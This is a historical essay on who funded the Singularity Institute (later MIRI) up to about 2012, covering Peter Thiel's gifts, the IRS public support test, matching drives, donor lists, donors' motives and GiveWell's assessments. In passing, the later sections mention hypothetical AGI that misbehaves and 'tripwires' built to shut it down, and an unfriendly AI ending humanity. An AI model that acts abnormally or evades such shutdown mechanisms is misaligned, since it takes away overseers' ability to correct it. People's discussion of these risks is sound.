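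Even so, the total sets an upper limit on Thiel's share. The institute received about $2.86 million in gifts from 2009 to 2012, and the three donors of 2007 gave another $323,000. If Thiel had given his entire $1,627,000 by the end of 2012, which he had not, he would have supplied at most 51% of the gifts since 2006, even with all 2008 gifts left out of the gifts counted. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* wondered whether Thiel gave more than everyone else combined. In 2007 and 2010, the two years with usable figures, he gave far less than the other donors combined.

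Without Thiel's money, the institute could have got through one bad year, but probably not two without making cuts. In 2010 it spent $644,669 and finished with a surplus of $270,229, slightly more than Thiel's gift, so without him it would roughly have broken even. In 2011 it ran a deficit of $9,388 and ended the year with net assets of $430,443, enough for about five months at that year's rate of spending. Losing $250,000 that year would have cut its reserves by more than half. This calculation leaves out any donors who gave because Thiel did, and tax returns can't show how many there were.

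### The public support test

American tax law gives a charity a reason of its own to avoid relying on a few rich donors. To remain a public charity, an organisation like the institute must show that enough of its money comes from the public. It does so on the IRS's *Schedule A*, which it must attach to its return. The rule itself is in the Treasury's regulations, and the calculation goes as follows:

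1. Add up the charity's total support over several years (five under the current rules, four before 2008). Gifts and investment income count. Ticket sales for the charity's own conference do not.
2. Work out 2% of that total.
3. Count each donor's gifts up to the 2% limit and ignore the rest. Gifts from governments and from other publicly supported charities count in full.
4. Divide the amount counted by total support.

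A charity passes if the result is at least one third. If it falls between 10% and one third, the charity can still qualify with other evidence, such as continued public fundraising and a board that represents more than a few private interests. A charity that fails altogether normally becomes a private foundation. Its donors then get less generous tax deductions, and it has to follow stricter rules and name its large donors in its public return.

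If a charity has three large donors, who give $400,000, $100,000 and $100,000, the result depends on how much it also receives in gifts that are each below the limit.

| | With $400,000 in small gifts | With $100,000 in small gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Total support | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| 2% limit | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Counted from the three large donors | $60,000 | $42,000 |
| Counted from small donors | $400,000 | $100,000 |
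| Public support | $460,000 | $142,000 |
| Share of total support | 46% | 20% |

The first charity passes comfortably. The second has to rely on other evidence, although its large donors gave exactly the same amounts.

Each donor above the limit adds exactly two percentage points toward the required one third, however much he gives, while small gifts count in full. Three large donors therefore add six points, and small gifts must make up a little over 27% of total support. That is about 38 cents in small gifts for every dollar from the large donors. With $600,000 in large gifts, as in the table, a charity needs about $226,000 in small ones to pass. If the donor of $400,000 doubled his gift, it would need about $376,000, and the first charity would still narrowly pass.

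If the test had covered only 2010, the limit would have been about $15,000, and about $235,000 of the $250,000 Thiel gave would not have counted as public support. The actual calculation pools several years, but it has much the same effect on a donor who gives every year.

In an appeal that supporters were quoting in the summer of 2011, the institute explained the 2% rule and warned that it was running short of public support. It pointed out that small donations allowed it to accept more from its major supporters. A $500 donation therefore paid for research and also allowed the institute to accept about $1,300 more from Thiel or another major donor. The institute continued to file as a public charity for 2011 and 2012, which suggests that it never fell below the 10% minimum. It also suggests that the small donors Reinhart had expected to find did exist, though they supplied much less of the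 money than he had thought.

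## Fundraising drives and published donor lists

The institute's tax returns give totals but name few donors. Its appeals to supporters identify some of the others, because the institute usually thanked the people who backed a drive, and in 2004 it published two months of gifts with the donors' names. The donors in these records were mostly transhumanists and technology entrepreneurs, joined after 2009 by readers of LessWrong, and none was an effective altruist organisation.

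Most of the drives were matching challenges, in which a few large donors promise to match other people's gifts up to a set sum. A challenge that meets a $100,000 target therefore brings in $200,000.

| Drive | Target | Matching donors | Outcome, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | $10,000 | Jason Joachim ($2,000); others sought | — |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Peter Thiel | Met in full |
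| From May 2007 | $400,000 | Thiel ($200,000, plus a conditional $50,000) and others | Fell short; about $270,000 by one recollection |
| Early 2010 | $100,000 | Several, not named | Met in full |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | — |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | Nineteen named backers | — |
| Winter 2011 | $100,000 | — | 20% filled in late December |
| Winter 2012 | $115,000 | — | — |

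### The Atkinses' founding money

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was a transhumanist well before he became a donor. He met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, where both had posted for several years before they started the institute. In *Re: singularity and exi-GIMPS team*, Atkins (1999) told other subscribers that he would like them to have their own distributed computing network, where anyone in a hurry could pay to go first.

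The institute did not take donations from the public until April 2001, when it received its tax exemption. It spread the news through friendly channels such as the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, where *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* told readers they could give by cheque, credit card or PayPal. For its first eight months, then, the institute presumably relied on money from Brian and Sabine Atkins.

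No appeal, bulletin or donor list gives a total for the couple's gifts. The closest figure comes from Yudkowsky, who said when their support ended in November 2002 that he was losing $24,000 a year and free housing. If they had paid him at that rate since the founding, the total would be about $55,000 plus the housing. But they may have started at a different rate, and they may also have paid the institute's other bills. Tax returns show that the institute took in less than $100,000 from all sources in 2000, and again in 2002, so the couple gave less than that through the institute in each of those years. Housing on their own property need not have passed through its accounts.

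In a message that Yudkowsky quoted, Atkins announced the end of his and Sabine's support but said that they would stay on the board and that the institute's main fund was still accumulating donations. Other people were evidently giving by then, though probably not much.

### The donors of spring 2004

The Singularity Institute's 2004 drive was meant to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. The institute would first find major donors to pledge a total of $10,000, and everyone else would then have 90 days to match it. When the institute sent out its May bulletin, it had one pledge, for $2,000, from Jason Joachim.

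The same bulletin named the donors for March and April:

| Donor | Gift | Over two months |
|---|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month | $300 |
| David Hansen | $100 a month | $200 |
| Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas | $10 a month each | $60 |
| Michael Wilson and an anonymous donor | $200 each | $400 |
| **Total** | | **$9,160** |

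The total assumes that the monthly donors paid in both months. Evans gave 76% of it, and Evans and Rauhala together gave 90%. In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky had expected a few large givers to supply about 80%, so donations were, if anything, more concentrated than he had predicted. One large gift can distort a two-month total, so the regular gifts are a steadier guide. They came to $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, about a tenth of the $32,000 a year that Yudkowsky had said he needed.

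These people most likely found the institute through transhumanist mailing lists. The bulletin went out on SL4, a list about transhumanism and superintelligence, and advertised TransVision 2004, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association. The institute was sponsoring the conference, and Nick Bostrom, who chaired the association, was due to speak. How most of the donors earned their money is unknown, except for Evans, who by 2010 was running a company that made mobile apps.

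In October the institute appealed to SL4 again, under the title "Donate Today and Tomorrow". Some subscribers wondered whether Yudkowsky could get an academic job instead, although he had no doctorate. Medina (2004), in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*, replied that lacking a doctorate need not stop him, since many journals hide authors' names from reviewers and a few universities award doctorates for published work. Medina added that even a doctoral student's stipend might leave Yudkowsky better placed to do his research than he was.

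### Thiel's two challenges

Fourteen months later, on 20 December 2005, the institute opened a challenge in which Thiel would match up to $100,000, and other donors had met it in full by 19 February 2006, according to Timelines. Those donors alone gave about eleven times as much in those two months as the spring 2004 donors had given in theirs. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the challenge closed.

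In May 2007 the institute announced a much larger drive, a $400,000 challenge to pay for a long-term research programme, and sought donors outside its usual circle. Boing Boing, a popular technology and culture blog, reported it in *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, on a tip from "Tyler", presumably Emerson. Thiel pledged $200,000 in matching funds, and another $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days, according to an extract from the announcement in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007).

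The drive did not meet its target. When two supporters later discussed the result from memory, one thought it had not reached halfway by the deadline, and the other recalled about $270,000. Thiel's recorded gift for 2007 fits the second figure better. He gave $125,000, five-eighths of what he had pledged. If that was his part of the match, and the rest of the challenge reached the same fraction of its goal, the drive raised about $250,000. He may have paid some of the match in 2008, in which case the total was higher.

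The blog Fight Aging! campaigned for research into longer healthy lives, and its author supported the Methuselah Foundation, which funded such research. The post also said that the foundation and the institute shared major donors, volunteers and supporters and "knock on many of the same doors". The author joked that a visitor to a strategy meeting might have to count heads to work out which organisation was holding it.

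Thiel, one of the shared donors, gave far more to anti-ageing research than to the institute. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to it through the foundation's prize fund, 35 times his first match for the institute. In the year GiveWell opened, the charity known to share donors with the institute worked on life extension.

### Drives after LessWrong opened

LessWrong let the institute raise money from people who had never been on a transhumanist mailing list. Its first drive there with a known total was the $100,000 challenge that closed on 28 February 2010. A few days before the deadline, the institute was still $11,840 short. It posted a last appeal on its blog, and LessWrong carried the appeal too. Readers wrote in the comments how much they had given. One was donating 22.5% of gross income that year. Another had just found a first job as a programmer and sent 100 Canadian dollars.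 A student asked whether to wait until the student loans were paid off, and Michael Vassar, the institute's president, advised giving now.

A running tally of gifts made since the appeal reached $4,500 from 45 donors, an average of $100 each. The drive met its target. Donors could choose a project to support, often an academic paper, but nearly four-fifths of the money went to the general fund. Staff reminded supporters at companies such as Google, Boeing and Microsoft that matching gifts from their employers would count towards the challenge, so they evidently expected donors there.

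The institute was still recruiting among transhumanists. Discover's *Ends today. Last Chance to Contribute to 2010 Singularity Research Challenge!* (2010) repeated the appeal on a science blog because about a third of its readers were sympathetic to transhumanism.

Late in 2010 Thiel tried to interest other rich people in eight nonprofits, including the institute. He invited them to an evening event and offered to match what they gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* put the attendance at roughly 200, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matched gifts from the guests and the same amount from Thiel. The other seven organisations were Singularity University, the X Prize Foundation, the SENS Foundation, Humanity Plus, the Foresight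 Institute, the Seasteading Institute and the Santa Fe Institute. Several of them worked on life extension, nanotechnology or other transhumanist causes. None was an effective altruist group, although GiveWell had been running for three years.

Two technology founders, Evans and Tallinn, backed the next challenge, which opened on 21 December 2010 with a target of $125,000. Evans had by then been giving for at least six years. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who lived in Estonia, was a more recent donor. Open Philanthropy (2011), in notes of a conversation with the institute's staff two months later, put the institute's costs at about $500,000 a year, so a challenge of this size, if fully matched, would have paid for about six months. Yudkowsky's salary was now about $80,000.

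The $125,000 drive of summer 2011 had nineteen backers, counting a married couple as one:

- **Donors from before LessWrong:** Edwin Evans, Rob Zahra and Brian Cartmell
- **PayPal:** Luke Nosek, who co-founded the company with Thiel and others
- **A company:** Quixey, a search start-up
- **LessWrong and its circle:** among others Mike Blume, John Salvatier, Zvi Mowshowitz, Guy Srinivasan, and Louie Helm, who worked for the institute

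Another backer was "Clippy", a LessWrong account whose anonymous owner posed as an AI that cares only about paperclips.

The winter drive that followed began badly. *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (Louie, 2011) listed the year's achievements and some plans, including seeking new funding by applying for grants and promoting a credit card for supporters. One reader gave $1,850. Another objected that the first plan listed was to hold the Summit, which they said already paid for itself, and offered to write a better appeal.

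The institute's last drive under its old name, in the winter of 2012, had a target of $115,000, about a third of what it reported from asset sales that year.

### Where the donors came from

| Source of money | Likely route to the institute | Donors | First known gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' internet business | Extropians list | Brian and Sabine Atkins | 2000 |
| Mostly unknown | Transhumanist mailing lists | Rauhala, Joachim and the smaller donors of 2004 | 2004 |
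| PayPal | Bay Area technology circles, after the institute moved there | Thiel, Nosek | 2005–06 (Thiel); by 2011 (Nosek) |
| Other technology companies | Mailing lists for Evans; unclear for Tallinn | Evans, Tallinn | 2004 (Evans); by 2010 (Tallinn) |
| Salaries, often from programming | LessWrong | Blume, Salvatier, Srinivasan, Brandon Reinhart | 2009 or later, for most |

The categories overlap. Evans came to the institute through the mailing lists, but his money puts him with the founders, and Atkins was both an entrepreneur and an Extropian. Two large donors, Zahra and Cartmell, cannot be placed with confidence. Together they gave $198,000 in 2007, more than Thiel did, but the appeals contain no account of how either came across the institute.

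The most visible change after 2009 was in who put up the matching money. Thiel had covered the whole match in 2005–06. In 2011, nineteen backers shared an only slightly larger match, averaging about $6,600 each. The nineteen included Evans, Zahra and Cartmell, who had been donating since before LessWrong's readers arrived.

The names on the donor lists changed more than the sources of the money, much of which still came from wealthy technology donors. It would have taken 2,500 donors like those in the LessWrong tally, giving $100 each, to match the $250,000 that Thiel gave in 2010. A few readers gave larger amounts, and their gifts also helped the institute pass the public support test.

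No effective altruist organisation appears in any of the appeals up to 2012. This is only weak evidence that the two movements were separate, because GiveWell and Giving What We Can mainly steered other people's donations and had little money of their own to grant. Some of the institute's supporters already knew about them. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2010 drive, one commenter said that with a lot of money to give, it would be tempting to give half to GiveWell or something similar, in case the fear of AI was irrational. Another swapped monthly donations with an American who supported Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The commenter paid Bostrom's institute and the American paid the Singularity Institute, so that both gifts counted as domestic for tax purposes. These remarks show that some people in the two circles knew of each other, and that one supporter cooperated with a supporter of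 the Oxford institute, but they don't show that effective altruists were funding the Singularity Institute.

### What the published lists leave out

MIRI still publishes a list of its largest donors, last updated in April 2026, but the list is a poor record of who funded the first decade. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history and names fewer than 200 of them. The list includes only donors who have given at least $5,000 in total and want to be recognised.

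Eight of the nineteen backers from summer 2011 are not on the current list under the names they used then. Nosek and Zahra are among the eight, although Zahra's gift in 2007 alone was far above the threshold. Of the eight people named as donors in the 2004 bulletin, only Evans, Rauhala and Joachim are on the current list.

The totals are also undated. Evans is listed at $639,196, and the $7,000 he gave in the spring of 2004 is equal to about 1% of that. For recent donors, MIRI includes "matching funds leveraged" in the totals, so some of the money listed under a donor's name may have come from someone else.

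The list has no dates, so it does not show when effective altruists began to give. It includes individuals who became well known in the movement, such as the essayist Brian Tomasik ($26,010) and the journalist Kelsey Piper ($35,728), and either could have given before or after 2012. Donations from organisations are easier to date. Open Philanthropy, now the largest donor on the list, made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016, according to Timelines. Two others, the Long-Term Future Fund and Raising for Effective Giving, did not exist in 2012.

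The list is better evidence of which donors kept giving. MIRI classes donors as recent if they gave at least $500 of their total in the past five years, and both Evans and Rauhala qualify. They were giving to the institute seven years before the vote on the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" and were still giving in the 2020s.

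## Why the early donors said they gave

Edwin Evans and Mikko Rauhala gave for about twenty years, but lists of gifts can't show why. Donors to the Singularity Institute might have wanted faster AI, safer AI, radical technology of every kind, or the most good per dollar. Their own explanations help identify their motives, especially the ones they gave at the time. Their other gifts and when they stopped giving also help, because each motive should lead to different choices.

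| Motive | Other things the donor would pay for | What would make the donor stop |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI | Companies and laboratories that build AI | The institute turning against speed |
| Safer AI | Other groups that work on the danger | A better group, or evidence that the danger is small |
| Radical technology in general | Life extension, nanotechnology, ocean cities | The institute becoming timid or conventional |
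| Most good per dollar | Whichever charity compares best, in any field | A cheaper way to do as much good |

### The founders and the donors of 2004

In January 2000, Yudkowsky planned to finish a superhuman AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. By his reasoning, building AI quickly was how to keep people safe, so a donor did not have to choose between speed and safety. If Brian and Sabine Atkins accepted this plan when they founded the institute with him, they were paying for both.

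The Atkinses stopped supporting Yudkowsky in November 2002 for financial reasons, but they stayed on the board. At about the same time, he gave up his plans to start coding. That would have given donors who only wanted speed a good reason to leave altogether, though the Atkinses may not yet have known that he had changed his mind.

When Evans and Rauhala gave in the spring of 2004, the institute was promising both to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to do so safely. Either promise could have appealed to a donor. The institute later gave up on building an AGI, and Yudkowsky now wants to halt AI research, yet both men kept giving. Anyone who mainly wanted AI sooner would probably have stopped years ago. Their later gifts therefore suggest that safety was their motive, although they are better evidence of what the two men wanted in the 2020s than in 2004.

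### Thiel's reasons while he was giving

In 2006 Peter Thiel publicly backed the Singularity Institute, which described its work as making AI beneficial rather than making it arrive sooner. He offered his first matching gift in the winter of 2005–06. The following May he moderated the first Singularity Summit with Tyler Emerson, and his hedge fund, Clarium Capital Management, co-sponsored it. In the press release, which Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list, the institute said its main goal was to ensure "the creation of beneficial AI" and listed global catastrophic risks among its fields of research.

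Thiel gave his fullest explanation at the second Summit, in September 2007, when the science journalist Ronald Bailey interviewed him for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". As a rule, he wanted to donate to worthwhile causes that no market would pay for, because the benefits were spread across all of humanity while a few people bore the costs. He looked for work that might take 20 to 40 years, too long for a company, and that was too unconventional for governments and universities. He thought such work was "systematically underfunded", and gave the institute and life extension as examples.

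Effective altruists later adopted a similar test by asking how neglected a cause is. But they also ask how much good another dollar would do there compared with elsewhere, which Thiel did not. He wouldn't put a probability on the singularity because he thought one-time events did not allow it. He said nobody could have put a number on the chance of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century either, yet people would have done well to worry about one. That is a sensible reason to pay attention to a danger, but it doesn't help a donor calculate how much good a gift would do.

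Bailey also asked about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued that people should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel called this "not even wrong". He said that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He wanted to "hit the accelerator really hard". He accepted that the technologies were dangerous and that people had to choose which ones to be more careful about, but he thought free countries would develop them more benignly. So he favored speed partly for the sake of safety, as Yudkowsky had in 2000.

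Thiel was not especially attached to AI. He told Bailey that the singularity might come through computers, but that it might also come through biotechnology, nanotechnology or changes to the human brain. He thought AI might be centuries away if computer chips stopped improving. Because he was unsure which technology would matter, he had good reason to back several, and he did. Besides research on ageing, he helped to pay for the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build ocean cities that would function as independent countries, according to a London Review of Books review of Max Chafkin's biography of him. That project suited his politics as well as his interest in technology, as he had also hoped that PayPal would loosen governments' control over money.

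At the 2009 Summit, Thiel was on a panel with Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. The New Atlantis reported that he said that once he had found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". This adds little evidence about why he gave, because he was answering a question from the chair, the institute's president Michael Vassar, who had asked the panellists when they realised they wanted to change the world.

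In December 2010, Thiel gave a speech inviting rich acquaintances to support eight nonprofits, including the Singularity Institute. Xconomy reported that he distinguished "extensive" technologies, which copy what already works, from "intensive" ones, which make the best things in the world dramatically better. He admitted that all eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders, and argued that anything truly new would. He made the same case for AI research, ocean cities and the reversal of ageing. Someone who gave mainly because AI might kill everyone would have had little reason to group the institute with the others, though it did get about five minutes to make its own case.

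Thiel also wanted his gifts to attract public attention. He told Fortune (2014) that a donor should pick an issue that "does some good on its own" and also draws attention to a broader set of issues. By that standard, a gift to the institute could succeed even if its research failed, as long as it got more people thinking about where technology was going. Publishers Weekly's *The Contrarian*, another review of Chafkin's book, says Chafkin portrays Thiel as an inconsistent "calculating operator". That is a reason to distrust any single statement of his, but his explanations of his giving from 2007 to 2014 are consistent with each other and with the range of causes he funded.

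Thiel had some contact with effective altruists, and he spoke at their first summit in 2013. By then he had been giving to the institute for seven years.

### Thiel's later account

In January 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union what he thought he had been funding. A blog post, *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), transcribes the passage. He said the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", while being a little careful. When he got back in touch with people by 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast. He thought the institute had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and gone from transhumanist to Luddite. He said an April 2022 post had confirmed his suspicion. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI and that MIRI should help it die with slightly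 more dignity.

The dates fit Thiel's giving, which ended in 2015, better than they fit the institute's history. Yudkowsky had put safety ahead of speed by late 2002, three years before Thiel's first known gift, and in the 2007 interview Thiel was the one who wanted to move faster. He may well have been remembering his own hopes as the institute's. But he was right that the institute had changed, because it had given up its plan to build an AGI.

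There are other reasons for caution. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* complained that Thiel had "grossly misquoted" a Nick Bostrom paper and had not engaged with any argument about AI risk itself. Thiel also invests in technology, so limits on AI could cost him money. His old donations are easier to reconcile with his present opposition to such limits if the institute was once accelerationist.

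Even so, in August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he found the frightening story about AI far more compelling than the hopeful one, and that effective altruists were winning the arguments.

Thiel was much harsher in four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. According to The Week's *Religion*, which cites The Washington Post, he said the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. Fortune (2026) reported the same two names in February from leaked recordings. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and that by July he had co-written two essays on the theme for the Catholic-leaning journal First Things.

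Thiel's theological argument against a halt restated an old objection. He had already said in 2007 that stopping dangerous technologies would take a totalitarian world state. His view had barely changed in eighteen years, while Yudkowsky had come to want a halt. Thiel's giving is therefore best explained by a taste for radical technology and a wish for faster AI, with some concern for safety. Those motives would also explain when he stopped giving.

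### Tallinn's reasons

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, explained his reasons for donating in the institute's December 2010 appeal. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they are the most intelligent species, that machines would take over that position this century, and that people would have only one chance to get the transition right. He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he concluded that the institute was worth following "across 10 time zones".

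Before Tallinn became a donor, he apparently spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good intellectual rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and found none. The institute's staff gave this account to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell in February 2011, according to notes that Open Philanthropy published. They did so after Karnofsky had complained that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, so they had an incentive to make the search sound thorough. Several days is also a short time to test a claim about the future of humanity.

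Tallinn's own words are better evidence. He spoke to Karnofsky by phone on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a paraphrase of the call that Karnofsky and Tallinn both edited, followed by six weeks of emails.

Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced papers or tools that were likely to make AI safer. Tallinn said he knew little about its research, but thought its most important contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He had first learned of the problem from the institute, and had found that AI developers were not always aware of it. He valued the Summit for spreading these ideas, but he thought tools were worth more than awareness and wanted the institute to try to build some. One of his examples was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms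 that would shut an AGI down if it began behaving abnormally.

Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" at 10% or more, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where the patient is trying to survive rather than make life a little better. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful work so early. Tallinn replied that even if the timing was not ideal, doing nothing would be much worse. When Karnofsky suggested that a team with real insight ought to produce saleable software along the way, Tallinn said this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have another use.

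The emails show how far his support depended on probabilities. Karnofsky expected the first AGI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. Tallinn answered that someone could turn such a system into an agent by connecting it to a simple "master" program that kept asking it for the best action and then carried the action out. Before one could write off the institute's work on these grounds, he argued, three things had to be true:

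- The first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind.
- It would have no harmful side effects.
- Nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI.

Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance that all three conditions would hold, and probably less than 1%. He was relying partly on a general rule that a claim with many "ANDs" is unlikely to be true. If the conditions were independent and each 90% likely, all three would hold only 73% of the time. To be 99% sure of all three, one would have to be about 99.7% sure of each. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident, and Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes.

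Tallinn conceded that anyone who did believe all this would see very little value in the institute's work. He also thought that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades and that its arrival would be irreversible. He was using the kind of expected-value reasoning that effective altruists favour, in a discussion with one of the founders of GiveWell. But he never compared the institute with a charity in another field. He even said that it seemed to have enough money for its current work, which would normally lead a donor seeking the most good per dollar to give elsewhere. He argued that with more funding the institute could expand its search for answers.

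Kahn (2020) gave a different account in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writing that Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind "first ignited" his concern, as it had Elon Musk's. The 2011 account is more credible because Tallinn edited it himself within months of becoming a donor, and DeepMind was only founded in 2010, the year he endorsed the institute. He had some reason to flatter the institute, since he was defending it to a charity evaluator, but he also volunteered that he barely knew its research, which would be an unlikely admission from someone trying to flatter it.

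Much of Tallinn's other giving had the same purpose. Kahn reports that Tallinn co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival and donated to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. When he gave cryptocurrency to the London company Faculty AI for work on present-day problems such as bias and privacy, he argued that more transparent systems might also make it safer to deploy an AI smarter than people. But he also put money into DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the technology he feared. A wish for safer AI explains his gifts to the Singularity Institute well, but it doesn't explain everything he did with his money.

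### The most good per dollar

In the appeal that carried Tallinn's endorsement, the institute began by asking readers whether they were interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as maximising the expected future benefit to humanity for each dollar given. Effective altruists would soon be making a very similar argument, but the institute published this one almost a year before the vote on the name "Centre for Effective Altruism". Tallinn's endorsement, further down, did not mention dollars, so the fundraisers' argument was evidently not the one that had persuaded the drive's best-known backer.

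It was aimed at people like LessWrong's readers, and some of them did think this way. The commenter who was tempted to split a large gift with GiveWell was thinking like a donor who wants to do good but is unsure which charity does the most. Brandon Reinhart's study of the tax filings also resembled GiveWell's work, although it covered a single charity. Other supporters had simpler reasons. A former visiting fellow who passed the December appeal on to LessWrong urged people to give mainly because the institute was finally getting its papers written.

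By 2010 the institute and its readers could have picked up this way of talking from GiveWell, but the 2004 bulletin offering "rational philanthropy" came too early for that. However, the bulletin went to transhumanists who already believed in the singularity and didn't need a comparison with other charities to be persuaded.

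## GiveWell's assessments of the institute, 2010 to 2016

By 2010 some of GiveWell's followers were asking it how much good a donation to the Singularity Institute did. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, answered them several times over the next six years, and the institute's staff replied at length. The two organisations were plainly separate during the exchanges up to 2012, so those exchanges are better evidence of how each saw the other than anything written later.

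### A first verdict in 2010

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post published that June, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor. All he knew about the issue came from reading Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and from talking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He planned to learn more, starting with that year's Singularity Summit, and encouraged interested readers to attend.

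Karnofsky liked the people better than the charity, writing that many of them thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible and that "in that sense their values overlap strongly with ours". This is some of the best evidence for a common milieu before effective altruism had a name. Karnofsky had nothing to gain by stressing the resemblance, since he was declining to recommend the institute, whereas its fundraisers were asking for money when they wrote about "optimal philanthropy" that December.

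In the comments, a reader named Paul Crowley asked whether any charity for people alive today could compete with one that made human extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky accepted the principle but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and donating to any existing group. He was troubled that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the staff. He also worried about Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and describes stakes so vast that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to justify paying.

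The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that voting in an important American presidential election is reasonable, even though a swing-state voter has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it. He calculated that an effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower that risk by one in a billion, which is worth seven lives on average with seven billion people alive. Karnofsky answered that if he were confident of the figures, he would spend money to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk that a billion people would die early. In the institute's case, he had no sense of the probability at all.

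### "Hold" or "sell"

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and others. He asked whether substantially more money would let the institute do more, and they said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They were considering better premises, and Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of research on poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. A team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the institute was still laying the groundwork.

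Karnofsky took this to mean that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He then asked whether it was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold", meaning that existing donors should keep giving but nobody new should start, or a "sell", meaning that existing donors should stop. The interview ended without an answer.

Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would be astronomically beneficial. His doubts were about the team. He wanted to see patents, publications or products that sold, because people with rare insight should be able to produce something that others had tried and failed to produce. The staff replied that the institute had often changed direction, and gave the example of Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had abandoned. They were wary of patents and products because knowledge that helps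 people build AI could also help them build a dangerous one. When Karnofsky said that as an outsider he would wait for results, they called this "a fair perspective" and said they were working to prove themselves.

Louie Helm, who became the institute's development director that September, later complained that Murray ran a student programme and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had set up the meeting, and that Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both sent him corrections. Neither withdrew the remark about a fair perspective. But in January 2012 Karnofsky told a reader of the GiveWell post that the institute's representatives now implied they could use more money, though they had shown no interest in explaining how.

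### The case against Friendly AI theory

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong rather than GiveWell's blog, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. GiveWell had recently started GiveWell Labs, which was open to charities of any kind, so it could no longer decline to judge the institute on the grounds that AI was outside its field. It still did not plan to recommend the institute. Karnofsky had shown a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, who said the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

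Karnofsky began with the institute's central project, a theory that would let programmers give an AI a "Friendly" utility function. A utility function is a formula that ranks possible outcomes, and the AI tries to bring about the highest-ranked one. Karnofsky wrote that even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the AI on. The programmers might have made a mistake in writing down their values, or failed to see where those values led. The AI might also have a flawed model of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

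In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) asked how anyone could know this in advance. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked what Karnofsky could see that 100 experts would miss. He conceded that 90% would be an understatement if the team relied on mathematical proof without making sure that it had proved the right thing.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) was glad that Karnofsky thought the problem was hard, and suggested that it might be even harder, because perhaps no one is unselfish enough to build a Friendly AI instead of one that would make him king of the universe. But he thought that not trying would be worse, because people would then almost certainly end up with an unfriendly AI. He thought the objection had force only if there was a safer alternative. Karnofsky disagreed, because there might be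 safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet.

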